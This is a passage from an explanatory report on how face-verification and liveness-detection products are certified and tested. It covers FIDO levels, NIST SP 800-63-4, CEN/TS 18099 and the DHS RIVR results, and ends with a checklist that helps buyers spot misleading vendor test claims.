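**FIDO certificates.** Two products with FIDO certificates may have met very different limits. A login component can pass at the lower levels even if 22 of 150 fakes succeed for each attack type. The maximum is 10 at the higher levels and for Face Verification. For Level 1 Face Verification, the laboratory needs to test only 25 people and show a false accept rate below 1%. The vendor must also claim a rate of 1 in 10,000 or better, but supports this claim with its own test data.

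Allgrove has said that FIDO added injection requirements to its component certification, but in version 4.1 they apply only to Face Verification. Vendors only have to document their protections, and the laboratory checks the documents. FIDO says later versions may include penetration testing.

Stephanie Schuckers presented changes in version 5.0 at the October 2026 FIDO conference, Biometric Update reported. Level 2 tests for Face Verification will need more people and have lower limits for false accepts and false rejects. The changes are meant to match NIST SP 800-63-4 more closely. In August, FIDO Alliance's *Face Verification Resource Documentation* still listed version 4.1 as active, so buyers should check the version on a certificate.

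NIST SP 800-63-4, the US guidelines for digital identity, now includes requirements for IAD, and its part on identity proofing requires independent evaluation of biometrics. iProov (2025) claimed to be the first vendor to meet the biometric requirements, citing a CEN/TS 18099 test and its FIDO certificate, among other evidence. Combining separate certificates is a sensible way to demonstrate compliance, but it doesn't show how the product responds to an attack designed to pass both PAD and IAD.

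None of the published scopes or procedures requires testing with adversarial perturbations. Patterned glasses fit the definition of a presentation attack instrument, so a laboratory could include them among the attack types it tailors to a product, but FIDO's tests focus on attacks that need minimal expertise. An injected adversarial picture falls within the scope of CEN/TS 18099, but that test checks whether the system detects the injection, so a good result doesn't mean that the matcher would resist the picture.

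The closest provision for adversarial examples is in ISO/IEC 19989-2, which covers testing recognition performance in security evaluations. In the passage that FIDO quotes, the standard includes attacks on captured data that exploit behaviour such as "algorithm weaknesses". This wording could cover adversarial examples but doesn't prescribe a test for them, so a bank that wants one has to commission it.

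### Results of the US government's tests

The RIVR results for PAD vary widely. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* covers six active systems, which DHS tested with live users, and 12 passive systems, which analyzed previously recorded samples. Three active systems but only one passive system met at least the minimum requirement for detecting attacks. Eight passive systems met the requirement for accepting genuine users, so most favored accepting users over rejecting attacks.

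| System | APCER | BPCER |
|---|---|---|
| Active, Identy.io | 0% | About 6% |
| Active, Idemia Public Security | 3.3% | 4.8% |
| Passive, Paravision | 1.7% | Below 0.5% |

Identy.io's system stopped every attack but did not meet the 5% limit for genuine users. Paravision's result shows that a passive check can perform well on both measures. The difference in method still matters because a test with recorded samples doesn't show how often people fail to complete the capture or how an attacker would react to instructions on the screen.

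Matching was much better, with 10 of 16 products meeting all the minimum requirements. Document validation was worse. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that only one of seven products met the requirements for both genuine and forged documents. Another rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and still accepted over 10% of forged ones. This matters for face recognition because the selfie is compared with the portrait on the document, so a fraudster who gets a document with his own portrait accepted can pass the face check without attacking it.

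In September 2026, DHS extended the programme to deepfakes and AI-generated identity documents (Kimery, 2026, *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs*). The new track compares how well detectors recognise deepfakes made with different methods. Each participating supplier is to contribute 1,000 deepfake images that its own detector catches but others might miss. Applications should open in December, and testing should continue into 2027.

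The contributions will give DHS a varied collection but also introduce a bias, because each detector should score close to 100% on its own supplier's images and no supplier will contribute a deepfake that its own product misses. DHS can reduce the bias by leaving each supplier's images out of that supplier's score, and it is also asking other organisations for attack data. The plan is to test whether products recognise deepfakes, so a product could score well and still miss an injected recording of the real customer.

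Buyers will also have trouble using the next results, because DHS will publish them under aliases unless a company chooses to identify itself. DHS plans to name companies by default from the third round. Until then, buyers can ask suppliers whether they took part and under which alias.

### Misleading results and how to recognise them

The counts in a test report are often more informative than the percentages. If a supplier reports that none of 8,500 attack frames succeeded, and each frame is treated as an independent attempt, the upper bound on the success rate is about 0.04%. In the Ghost Attack study, nearly the same number of frames came from 100 videos. If the supplier's frames did too, and each video was an independent attempt, the bound is about 3%.

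| Problem | How it shows | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| The threshold comes from another pipeline | The report cites a paper or a default setting for the threshold, with no false match rate (FMR) measured on this system | FMR and wrongful rejections at this threshold, with this detector and crop |
| Nobody adapted the attack to the system | The attacks are older than the defence, or the testers made them for another model or crop | A second round by a tester who knows the defence |
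| The testers fed in images after the detector | No attempt fails at detection, and every input is already an aligned face | Counts that start at the camera or the upload form |
| The vendor selected the attacks | The report doesn't explain who chose them, or they match the examples used in training | Attacks chosen by the laboratory, some of them unknown to the vendor |
| Frames count as attempts | There are far more attempts than people and sessions could account for | The numbers of people, fakes, sessions and frames |

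Feeding images in after the detector is a legitimate way to study one component. The T-shirt study did so to measure matching and reported separately how often the detectors found the shirt. The matching rate becomes misleading when a supplier presents it as the success rate against the whole system.

The date of the test also matters. The laboratory evaluated iProov's product in June 2024, and the certificate runs until January 2028. In the US, an organisation certified under the previous version of the NIST guidelines can wait until its next three-yearly assessment to adopt the new one, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*, so its current certificate may predate the requirement for injection attack detection.
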